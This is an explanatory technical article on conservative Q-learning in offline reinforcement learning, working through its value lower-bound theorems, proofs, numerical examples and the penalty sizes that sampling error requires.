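# What conservative Q-learning's value lower bound does and does not guarantee

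## What is conservative Q-learning, and why does it aim low?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a method of offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. "Offline" means that the program learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no further trials in the environment. Standard methods trained this way tend to predict far more reward than the learned behaviour goes on to earn. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL to correct this by adding a penalty that lowers the predictions. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the predicted value of a way of behaving is then at or below its true value.

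The method is still in use. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to train simulated robots. The procedure applies CQL's full penalty while training on stored data, then a smaller one once the robots gather new experience, because the full penalty can hold back later improvement.

### States, actions and values

Researchers in this field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

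For example, suppose a delivery robot starts each run at a depot, where its only action is to drive to a junction, which earns nothing. At the junction it can take the corridor, which earns 10, or the ramp, which makes the parcel late and earns 2. Either choice ends the run. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts nine tenths as much.

A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The policy value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. The policy value is therefore the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the robot chooses its action at the junction by tossing a coin, the policy value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 there and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 at the depot.

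Learning algorithms find Q-values by repeating a step called the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The new estimate for an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, calculated from the current estimates. Q-learning replaces the policy's average with the maximum over a′, so that it estimates the values of the best policy. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain that repeating this update works when the learner knows the rewards and transition probabilities, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls to 9 or less, then to 8.1 or less, and so on towards zero.

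### Why values run high on a fixed dataset

Learning offline is useful in practice because trials cost money and can do damage, while records are often plentiful. Each transition in the dataset D consists of a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state. The behaviour policy π_β is the policy that produced these transitions. Its empirical version, π̂_β, is the observed frequency of each action in each recorded state.

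Suppose the robot's log holds 100 runs, all through the corridor. A neural network fitted to this log will also return a number for the ramp, since it returns a number for any input. Suppose that number is 15. The log contains no ramp runs that could correct it. The Q-learning update at the depot takes the larger of 10 and 15 and gives 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, although the best possible value is 9. Under the resulting policy, the robot drives up the ramp and earns 2.

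Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* why such errors are systematic. The update needs Q-values for whatever actions the current policy would take next, and for actions missing from the dataset, those values are guesses. Training also moves the policy towards actions with high Q-values, so it favours guesses that happen to be too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would then try the ramp, collect its reward of 2, and the estimate would drop. In offline training, the robot never tries the ramp, so the estimate isn't corrected this way. Unfamiliar states do less harm during training because the update evaluates Q only at recorded states, but they matter once the policy runs in the world.

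The errors also spread. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the total error ζ after k rounds by the fresh error δ of that round plus the discounted error from the round before:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

If fresh errors never exceeded 1, the total would settle at 10 or below with γ = 0.9. But training never directly reduces the fresh error at an action outside the data, so it doesn't keep that error below 1 or any other limit. In their experiment, they trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on expert runs of a simulated running robot. The learned policy's returns were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. Kumar and Singh's later article for general readers, *Offline reinforcement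 learning* (2021), reports estimates of around 10^10 in some cases. These results predate CQL and come from algorithms with no correction for offline use. Researchers are still studying the underlying problem, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes it to the absence of new experience that could correct the estimates.

More data from the same behaviour policy does not help, because it leaves out the same actions. Chen and colleagues give a small example that needs neither a network nor a Bellman update. Two actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0, and each observed reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains one sample of the worse action, and every other sample is of the better one. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed average picks the worse one at least 7.5 percent of the time, however long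 the log grows.

Their remedy is to subtract from each average a penalty that shrinks as samples accumulate:

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

Here A is the number of actions, N_a is the number of samples of action a, and δ, which earlier stood for an error, is now the probability of failure that the designer will accept. At δ = 0.05, the action with one sample loses about 3.2, and an action with a thousand samples loses about 0.1. The better action is now chosen almost every time.

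Conservative Q-learning aims low because an estimate that is too high can steer the policy toward a bad action, and offline training provides no way to discover the error. An estimate that is too low may make the policy miss a good action, which is a real loss, but it does not steer the policy toward a bad one.

### The two CQL objectives

Several earlier offline methods dealt with the problem by restricting the policy to actions that resemble the recorded ones, and most of them first had to fit a separate model of the behaviour policy. CQL leaves the policy unrestricted and instead changes the Q-values by adding one term to the training loss. Kumar and colleagues give two forms of this loss. In both, y is the Bellman target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state as estimated in the previous round.

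The simpler form has a one-sided penalty:

$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\; a\sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The squared term is the ordinary one and fits the Q-values to the data. The term in front of it is α times the average Q-value under a chosen action distribution μ. Since training minimises the sum, this term lowers the Q-values of the actions μ favours. The penalty weight α sets how strongly it does so relative to fitting the data. The designer chooses only the distribution over actions. The states still come from the dataset, because training evaluates Q only at recorded states.

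The two-sided penalty also subtracts the average Q-value under the empirical behaviour policy:

$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\; a\sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\; a\sim \hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) \;+\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The subtracted average raises the estimated values of recorded actions. Overall, the penalty lowers the estimated value of an action that is more probable under μ than in the dataset, raises it for one that is less probable, and has no net effect when the two probabilities are equal. If μ equals π̂_β, the two averages cancel and the penalty is zero.

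The robot shows the difference in numbers. CQL's basic theorems assume that every action appears in the data, so let 90 of the 100 runs now take the corridor and 10 the ramp. The policy under evaluation is the coin toss, μ is that same policy, and α is 1. Solving each minimisation at the junction gives:

| At the junction | True value | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 9.44 | 10.44 |
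| Ramp | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| Coin-toss policy | 6 | 3.22 | 4.22 |

The ramp's value falls much further than the corridor's because only a tenth of the records counteract the penalty on it. CQL thus lowers the values of rare actions more, without counting samples. The size of the reduction depends on each action's share of the records, not on the total number. With α fixed, 10,000 runs in the same proportions would give exactly this table, whereas the penalty in Chen and colleagues' example would shrink tenfold.

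Most of the original experiments use a version that computes μ from the Q-values. It chooses the μ that maximizes the penalty plus a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. This turns the pushed-down average into log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum Q-value. With the earlier estimates of 10 for the corridor and 15 for the ramp, the expression equals 15.007, and more than 99 percent of its downward push falls on the ramp.

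The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed penalty weight α. Alternatively, an automatic rule can adjust α based on the gap between Q-values outside the data and Q-values inside it.

### The claim, and the reward it refers to

The abstract of the CQL paper promises a Q-function such that "the expected value of a policy under this Q-function lower ...". In symbols, with hats for learned quantities:

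$$\hat V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\hat Q^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; V^\pi(s)$$

The lower bound is proven only under certain conditions on α and the data, and with a finite dataset it holds only with high probability.

The two-sided penalty gives a lower bound only on the policy's expected value. In the table, it puts the policy's average at 4.22, below the true 6, but it puts the corridor at 10.44, above the true 10. The one-sided penalty achieves a pointwise lower bound in the table, meaning that no action's value is overestimated, but it lowers the average to 3.22. Kumar and colleagues prefer the weaker property. They argue that evaluating and improving a policy typically takes only its average value, and that forcing every Q-value below the truth lowers that average more than necessary.

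Kumar and colleagues define the environment with a reward function r(s, a), which also supplies the rewards in the dataset. The "true value" V^π is the expected discounted sum of those rewards. It is "true" in the sense that it is an exact expectation rather than an estimate from limited data, which doesn't imply that r is the right reward for the task.

The recorded reward is the set of reward numbers stored in the dataset, which are CQL's only information about what the task is for. The intended reward is the reward function that would express what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose the people who run the robot's building also want the corridor kept free for stretchers, but the log records only the reward for delivery. The coin-toss policy's true value, as the theorem defines it, is still 6, because r does not include keeping the corridor free.

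The distinction is older than CQL, but the word "true" can be confusing because it is used in two senses. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) separates the "proxy" reward function that a designer specifies from the "true" one that the designer has in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also uses "true reward" for the designer's preferences over outcomes, and assumes that these are too complex to write down exactly. In the CQL theorems, "true" refers to value under the reward function that produced the recorded rewards, which may be only a proxy.

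Sometimes researchers fill in the recorded rewards themselves, long after the behaviour. Kumar and Singh describe a robot that learned to take an object out of a drawer using CQL. Part of its training data came from unrelated earlier behaviour without rewards, and the researchers labelled every transition in that part with a reward of zero. For a policy trained on such data, the "true value" in the bound is its value under those labels.

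## What do the lower-bound theorems say, and how are they proved?

The proofs are easiest to follow in an idealised case where a table stores a separate Q-value for every state and action, the data include every action at every state, and the averages in the data equal the true expectations. With no sampling error, the observed action frequencies π̂_β equal the behaviour policy π_β, and only the penalty can make CQL's estimates differ from the true values under the recorded reward.

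### From the loss to the update

In a table, changing one Q-value leaves the others alone, so training can minimise the loss one entry at a time. Let d(s) be the share of the data that comes from state s. The one-sided loss contains the entry Q(s, a) in two places:

$$\alpha\, d(s)\,\mu(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d(s)\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2$$

The penalty counts in proportion to how often μ picks the action, and the squared error in proportion to how often the data contain it. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero and cancelling d(s) gives the update for round k + 1:

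$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

So each round computes the ordinary Bellman target y and then subtracts α times a ratio. Because π_β is in the denominator, the subtraction lowers the values of rare actions more. This is also why the theorems need every action that μ might pick to appear in the data. If π_β(a|s) were zero, no squared error would limit Q(s, a), and training could lower the loss forever by pushing Q(s, a) towards minus infinity.

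The two-sided loss has the extra term −α d(s) π_β(a|s) Q(s, a), and the same calculation gives

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The only difference is that each round adds α back to every entry, and this constant changes which kind of lower bound holds.

### How the penalties add up

A penalty at one state also lowers the values of the states that lead to it, because the Bellman target includes the discounted value of the next state. To add up these effects, let P^π be the transition matrix whose entry for (s, a) and (s′, a′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′ and that π then chooses a′. The Bellman target is then r + γP^πQ̂^k.

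The penalty does not depend on the current Q-values, so it cancels when one compares two different starting tables. Their difference therefore shrinks just as it does under ordinary Bellman updates, and the penalised updates also converge to a single fixed point. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) uses this contraction argument to prove a value bound for a related penalty. At the fixed point of the one-sided update, another round changes nothing:

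$$\hat Q^\pi = r + \gamma P^\pi \hat Q^\pi - \alpha\,\frac{\mu}{\pi_\beta}$$

Collecting the Q̂ terms on the left and solving gives

$$\hat Q^\pi = (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r \;-\; \alpha\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\left[\frac{\mu}{\pi_\beta}\right]$$

Here, I is the identity matrix. The first term is the true Q^π, since it solves the same equation without a penalty. The second term is therefore the whole error.

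This step requires I − γP^π to have an inverse. Jamieson gives a short proof that it does in slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning. Let m be the largest absolute value among the entries of a nonzero vector x. Each entry of P^πx is a weighted average of the entries of x, so its absolute value is at most m. Subtracting γP^πx from x therefore leaves at least one entry with absolute value at least (1 − γ)m. So I − γP^π never sends a nonzero vector to zero, and a square matrix with that property has an inverse.

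For the lower bound, the inverse must also have no negative entries. Otherwise a penalty at one state could raise the estimate at another. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) proves this by expanding the inverse as a series:

$$(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} = I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$$

The matrix (P^π)^t holds the probabilities of getting from one state-action pair to another in t steps. Probabilities are never negative, so the sum has no negative entries. Each entry of the inverse is the expected number of visits to one pair when starting from another, with later visits discounted. Each row of the inverse sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

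The error at a state-action pair is thus α times the expected discounted sum of the penalty ratios from that pair onward when following the policy.

### The pointwise bound: Theorem 3.1

The ratio μ/π_β is never negative, and neither are the entries of the inverse. The one-sided penalty therefore cannot raise any Q-value above its true value. Theorem 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues is this result with an allowance for sampling error. Write G for the inverse (I − γP^π)⁻¹. For any μ that picks only actions found in the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded state s and every action a satisfy

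$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) \le Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha\,\big[G\,(\mu/\hat\pi_\beta)\big](s,a) + \big[G\,e\big](s,a), \qquad e(s,a) = \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Here e(s, a) is an upper bound on the sampling error that one round can add at a state-action pair, and G adds up these errors over the run. R_max is the largest possible absolute reward, N(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the data, and C is a constant that depends on δ and on how much rewards and transitions vary. If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, Q̂^π is a pointwise lower bound. Without sampling error, any α above zero is enough.

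The theorem does not require μ to resemble the policy under evaluation, because a ratio of two probabilities is never negative, whatever μ is.

In the preprint, Kumar and colleagues state that without sampling error the estimates are strictly below the true values. In the conference version, they state that the estimates are at or below the true values (≤). The weaker form is correct, because if μ never picks some action and that action ends the run, no penalty reaches its entry and the estimate equals the true value.

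### The bound on the average: Theorem 3.2

With the two-sided penalty, the term that accumulates is μ/π_β − 1, which is negative for any action that μ picks less often than the behaviour policy does. Such an action exists whenever the two distributions differ, since both sum to 1. The argument for the pointwise bound therefore fails.

A bound on the policy's average survives if μ is the policy π itself. Averaging the two-sided update over the actions of π gives an update for the policy value:

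$$\hat V^{k+1}(s) = \big(\text{Bellman target for } \hat V^k\big)(s) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

The sum is the mismatch term, D_CQL. It includes negative contributions from the actions that π takes less often than the behaviour policy, so its sign isn't obvious. Kumar and colleagues settle the matter by writing the first π as (π − π_β) + π_β:

$$\sum_a \pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_\beta}-1\right) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi-\pi_\beta)^2}{\pi_\beta} + \sum_a (\pi-\pi_\beta) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi-\pi_\beta)^2}{\pi_\beta}$$

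The sum of π − π_β is zero because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The remaining term is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree on every action. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this term is the Pearson chi-squared divergence.

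The sign makes intuitive sense because the penalty is largest on actions that π takes more often than they appear in the data, and those actions also carry the most weight in π's average. The actions whose values go up are ones that π takes relatively rarely.

Solving for the fixed point as before gives Theorem 3.2. With μ = π, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded state s satisfies

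$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\,\big[G\,D_{\mathrm{CQL}}\big](s) + \big[G\,e\big](s)$$

In this formula G and e refer to states rather than state-action pairs, so e depends on the number of records of each state. D_CQL compares π with the observed frequencies π̂_β. A large enough α again outweighs the sampling error, and without sampling error any α above zero gives V̂^π(s) ≤ V^π(s). In that case the formula is an equality without its last term, so the estimate falls below the true value by α times the discounted sum of the mismatch terms along the policy's path.

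The theorem's title calls this bound "tighter" than the one from the one-sided penalty. In the exact case, each two-sided update adds back α, and in a task that never ends these amounts add up to α/(1 − γ) at every state and action. With γ = 0.99 and α = 5, the difference between the two estimates is 500 units of reward. When π equals the behaviour policy, the two-sided estimate is exact, while the one-sided estimate is too low by the full α/(1 − γ).

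### A worked example

The smallest task that shows all of this has one state, and every action leads back to it. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0.5, with discount factor γ = 0.5. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. The policy π under evaluation picks the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The penalty weight α is 0.1, and μ = π.

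The policy earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 per step on average. The inverse of I − γP^π is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the true policy value is 1.9. The mismatch term is 0.9 × (1.8 − 1) + 0.1 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.64. The chi-squared form gives the same result, 0.4²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 0.64. The two-sided estimate is therefore 1.9 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.64 = 1.772.

| | True value | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
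|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1.95 | 1.606 | 1.806 |
| Second action | 1.45 | 1.266 | 1.466 |
| Average under π | 1.9 | 1.572 | 1.772 |

With the two-sided penalty, the second action's estimated value is 1.466, above its true value of 1.45, so Theorem 3.2 cannot be strengthened to a pointwise bound. Kumar and colleagues mention that a counterexample can be built with three states and two actions, but this single-state example is enough.

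The overestimate is small because two effects mostly cancel. The policy picks the second action only a fifth as often as it appears in the data, so the update adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 to that action's estimated value. After that action the agent follows the policy, whose estimated value is 0.128 too low. Discounting by one step halves this error to 0.064, which leaves an overestimate of 0.08 − 0.064 = 0.016.

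At larger γ, the second effect outweighs the first. In this task, the overestimate disappears once γ exceeds 5/9, and at γ = 0.9 the Q-values of both actions are too low. More generally, in the exact case with μ = π, no Q-value exceeds its true value by more than α, because the direct addition is at most α and the values of later states are at or below their true values.

The example also shows that both bounds apply to only one policy at a time. A different policy that always picks the second action earns 0.5 per step, so its true value is 1. Its value in the table is 1.466 with the two-sided penalty and 1.266 with the one-sided penalty, both too high. A Q-value assumes that π chooses every action after the first, and here π mostly chooses the better one. Even a pointwise lower bound on Q^π therefore may not be a lower bound on the value of another policy.

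### How much room the proof leaves

In each round, the two-sided penalty lowers the average by exactly α times the mismatch term, so later researchers could work out how much of that reduction they can undo. Zhang and colleagues raise the values of recorded actions more strongly than CQL does. In each state, they take the average over recorded actions that the penalty subtracts and multiply it by 1 + c, where c is the smaller of the mismatch term and a fixed cap. The average then falls by α times the difference between the mismatch term and c, which cannot be negative because c never exceeds the mismatch term.

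In the example, a cap of 0.5 leaves 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14, and the estimate rises from 1.772 to 1.872. With a cap of 0.64 or more, nothing is left and the estimate equals the true value of 1.9. The bound is then tight, but it leaves no margin for sampling error.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the theorem in another way. Each of their updates uses several consecutive recorded steps and estimates the value of a mixture with weight λ on the behaviour policy and 1 − λ on π. They prove that this estimate is also a lower bound on the mixture's true value when α is large enough. The two-sided penalty averages to zero under the behaviour policy, so only π's share of the mixture, 1 − λ, contributes to the average penalty. With λ = 0.5, the average penalty per update in the example would halve from 0.64α to 0.32α.

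### Why the subtracted average must come from the data: Theorem D.3

The two-sided penalty raises the values of actions in proportion to how often they appear in the data. A designer might prefer to raise other actions, such as only the better of the recorded ones. To see what happens then, replace the subtracted distribution π̂_β in the loss with an arbitrary distribution ν. The update becomes

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)-\nu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

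The denominator is still π_β because the squared error is still averaged over the data. With μ = π, the average penalty under π is α Σ π(π − ν)/π_β. By Theorem D.3, only ν = π_β guarantees a lower bound for every policy π.

Kumar and colleagues prove it by looking for the policy that makes this sum as small as possible. For a given ν, the worst case is the policy halfway between ν and the behaviour policy, π = ½ν + ½π_β. Putting it into the sum gives

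$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(\pi-\nu)}{\pi_\beta} = \frac14\left(1-\sum_a\frac{\nu^2}{\pi_\beta}\right) = -\frac14\sum_a\frac{(\nu-\pi_\beta)^2}{\pi_\beta}$$

This is minus a quarter of the chi-squared divergence between ν and π_β, so it is negative unless the two are equal. A negative penalty raises the policy's value.

In the one-state task, let ν be (0.9, 0.1), which mostly raises the better action's Q-value. The worst-case policy is (0.7, 0.3), whose true value is 1.7. The sum is −0.16, and the estimate is 1.732, which is above the true value.

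The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for all policies, so another ν can still work for a particular policy. For π = (0.9, 0.1), the choice ν = (0.6, 0.4) gives a sum of 0.48. The sum is positive, so the bound holds, and it is tighter than the bound from ordinary CQL, where the sum is 0.64. But for π = (0.55, 0.45) the same ν gives −0.01, and the estimate is slightly too high. Since the policy changes throughout training, a designer can't easily know in advance which ν would be safe.

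In the conference version, Kumar and colleagues add an exception. Another ν also gives a lower bound if the squared error is re-weighted so that its actions follow ν too. The re-weighting replaces π_β with ν in the denominator, and the average penalty becomes α times the chi-squared divergence between π and ν, which is never negative. The proof therefore requires the distribution that raises Q-values to match the one that weights the squared error. Using the dataset for both is the simplest way to do this.

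### The bound while the policy is still changing: Theorem 3.3

Theorem 3.2 covers a fixed policy, with μ equal to that policy. Full CQL training improves the policy, and the most common version computes μ from the current Q-values instead. This μ_k is the soft-greedy policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q̂^k(s, a). The policy being trained, π_{k+1}, follows the soft-greedy policy but may not match it.

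The bound can fail if μ and the policy differ enough. In the one-state task, suppose μ is (0.1, 0.9) and the policy is (0.9, 0.1). The penalty then falls mainly on the action the policy rarely takes. Its average under the policy is −0.64α, so the estimate is 2.028, above the true value of 1.9.

Theorem 3.3 limits how far apart they may be. It measures the distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, and it assumes that this distance is at most ε. The estimated value of π_{k+1} is then a lower bound if

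$$\sum_a \mu_k\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\pi_\beta}-1\right) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\cdot\max_a \frac{\mu_k}{\pi_\beta}$$

On the left is the mismatch term of the soft-greedy policy. On the right is the most that the difference between the policies could take away from it. The proof splits the average penalty under the actual policy into these two parts:

$$\sum_a \pi_{k+1}\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\pi_\beta}-1\right) = \sum_a \mu_k\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\pi_\beta}-1\right) - \sum_a (\mu_k-\pi_{k+1})\,\frac{\mu_k}{\pi_\beta}$$

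In the last sum, at most ε of probability moves between actions, and each unit of it is weighted by at most the largest ratio. If the inequality holds, the average penalty can't be negative. The penalty weight α multiplies both parts, so it cancels from the condition, but it still affects the Q-values from which training derives μ_k.

Suppose again that the data contain two actions equally often, and that their current Q-values differ by about 2.2. The soft-greedy policy is then (0.9, 0.1). Its mismatch term is 0.64 and its largest ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the condition allows any ε up to 0.64/1.8, or about 0.356. An actual policy of (0.6, 0.4) is at a distance of 0.3, so it meets the condition. Its average penalty is 0.16α, which is much less than 0.64α but still positive.

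The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy of (0.5, 0.5) is at a distance of 0.4 and fails the condition, yet its average penalty is zero, so the update does not raise the policy's value. In this example, the penalty turns negative only beyond that distance. The allowance ε shrinks quickly as the soft-greedy policy approaches the data. When the soft-greedy policy is (0.55, 0.45), the mismatch term is 0.01 and the largest ratio is 1.1, so ε is about 0.009.

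Kumar and colleagues describe the assumption as slow change in the policy. In their experiments they gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, lower than the Q-function's, and cited this theorem as the reason. But ε measures the policy's distance from the soft-greedy policy, not how fast the policy changes. A slowly changing policy won't stay close to the soft-greedy policy if changes in the Q-values move the soft-greedy policy away too fast.

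The preprint presents Theorem 3.3 as covering every variant of CQL and all states. The conference version narrows it to the variant with the soft-greedy μ and to states in the dataset.

The notation further restricts the theorem, which compares V̂^{k+1} with V^{k+1}. Kumar and colleagues describe V^{k+1} in the text as the actual policy value, but in the appendix they define the Q-function without a hat at round k as the result of k exact, unpenalised updates. That result approaches the policy's true value only as k grows.

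The difference matters when the first estimates are too high. If the rewards in the one-state task change to −1 and −0.5 and the policy stays fixed at (0.9, 0.1), the policy's true value is −1.9. With μ equal to the policy and all Q-values starting at zero, one round of exact updating gives −0.95 and one round of CQL gives −1.014. The CQL estimate is below the exact one, as the theorem guarantees, but still far above the true value. It first falls below the true value in the fourth round, at −1.901, and converges to −2.028. For a fixed policy, starting from estimates at or below the true values avoids this problem, because each update then keeps them there.

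## How much data and how large a penalty does the bound need?

With exact averages, any α above zero gives a lower bound. A finite dataset can contain runs that went better than average by chance. These raise the estimate, and the penalty must be large enough to offset the increase. The size required depends on the number of records, the range of the rewards and the policy.

### The sampling error in one update

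For a recorded state and action, let r̂ be the average reward in the data and T̂ the observed frequency of each next state. Kumar and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded pair satisfies

$$|\hat r - r| \le \frac{C_r}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}, \qquad \sum_{s'}\big|\hat T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a)\big| \le \frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Here r and T are the true expected reward and transition probabilities, and N(s, a) is the number of records of the pair. An error in the reward enters the Bellman target directly. An error in the frequencies matters more when the next states have large values, and the proof takes 2R_max/(1 − γ) as the largest size a Q-value can have. One update is then off by at most

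$$\frac{C_r + 2\gamma\, C_T R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

The theorems use a shorter form of this, e = C·R_max/((1 − γ)√N). With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward R_max = 1, C = 1 and N = 100 visits, e is 1/(0.01 × 10) = 10. True values in such a task lie between −100 and 100.

Setting C to 1 is optimistic. For an action with only two possible next states, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a C_T of about 2.7 at 95 percent confidence. This value of C_T alone makes the error term about 54.

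The version that Kumar and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS left the counts out of the error term. One reviewer objected that the results then did not improve with more data, and that the assumption generally holds only for pairs with enough records, "say 30". The revised preprint restores the counts but doesn't set a minimum number of records.

### The threshold on α

At each state, the two-sided penalty lowers the policy's average by α times the mismatch term D_CQL, while sampling error raises it by at most e. Both effects add up along the policy's path in the same way, so the estimate is a lower bound if the penalty is at least as large as the error at every state:

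$$\alpha \;\ge\; \max_s \frac{e(s)}{D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)}$$

Suppose the error term is 10 everywhere and the behaviour policy picks two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives the α needed to lower-bound the average value under π when μ = π.

| Policy | Mismatch term | α needed, two-sided penalty | α needed, one-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.78 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.028 | 360 | 9.7 |
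| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | no α is enough | 10 |

The bound needs a far larger penalty weight α when the policy is close to the data than when it departs from them. If the policy matches the observed action frequencies exactly, the two terms of the penalty cancel, and the estimate is the same as it would be without the penalty, including any sampling error.

With the one-sided penalty, an α equal to the error term is enough for every policy, because the penalty lowers the average by α(D_CQL + 1), which is never less than α. The amount that the two-sided penalty adds back makes the bound tighter in the exact case, but it also makes the threshold depend on the policy.

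The threshold is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The value estimate at a state with no mismatch can still be a lower bound if the policy later reaches states where the penalty exceeds the error.

In another respect the figures are too low, because they use the number of visits to the state, as the main theorem does, while the assumption concerns individual actions. With 100 visits, the rarer action has only about 10 records. Weighting each action's error by the policy's probabilities raises the requirement from 5.6 to 11.9 for the first policy and from 360 to 417 for the second. The formula in Kumar and colleagues' appendix uses the smallest action count and gives 17.8 and 1,138 for the two policies.

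More data lowers the threshold, but slowly, because quadrupling the visits only halves the error. With state counts again, α = 5 is enough for the policy (0.5, 0.5) after 127 visits to each state, and for (0.95, 0.05) after 518,400.

### When the required penalty is too large to be useful

One reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper doubted that the theorems mattered in practice, because the required α could be a large multiple of the largest possible Q-value. The example supports this concern, since the second policy needs an α of 360 when the largest possible Q-value is 100.

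An error of up to 10 per step can add up to 10/(1 − γ) = 1,000 over a long run. A penalty that cancels it also subtracts 1,000, so the estimate can be anywhere from 2,000 below the true value to equal to it. No true value is below −100, so filling the table with −100 would give a tighter lower bound without any training. The summed error falls to 200, the full width of the range of possible values, only at 2,500 visits per state, and reducing it to 10 takes a million visits per state. These are worst-case figures. In a real dataset, errors at different states partly cancel, but the guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

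Such a large penalty also violates an assumption behind the error term, that no Q-value exceeds 2R_max/(1 − γ) = 200 in size, because it produces an estimate of −1,000. Kumar and colleagues suggest clamping, which resets any Q-value outside the range to the nearest limit. With the one-sided penalty, clamping preserves the lower bound because a Q-value raised to −200 is still below every possible true value.

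With the two-sided penalty, clamping the value estimates can invalidate the lower bound. Consider a task with one state, two actions, rewards of 0 and a γ of 0.99. The behaviour policy is (0.99, 0.01), the policy being evaluated is (0.9, 0.1), and α is 1,100, which is less than the 1,138 that a different state might require. In each round, the penalty raises the first action's value by 1,100 × (1 − 0.9/0.99) = 100 and lowers the second's by 9,900. Clamping stops the second at −200, while the first climbs to the upper limit of 200. The policy's estimated value settles at 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 200 = 160, although its true value is 0.

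### The settings used in experiments

Kumar and colleagues did not compute the threshold in their experiments. For simulated robots, they tried both a fixed α of 5.0 and an automatic rule for setting it, and they report most results with the rule. For Atari video games, they fixed α at 4.0 when training on 1 percent of the available samples, at 1.0 for 10 percent, and at 0.5 for the first 20 percent of another agent's training run. Lowering α as data increases is consistent in direction with the theory, under which ten times as much data should lower the threshold by a factor of about 3.2. But they used each value for every game, regardless of its visit counts, and for every policy that arose during training.

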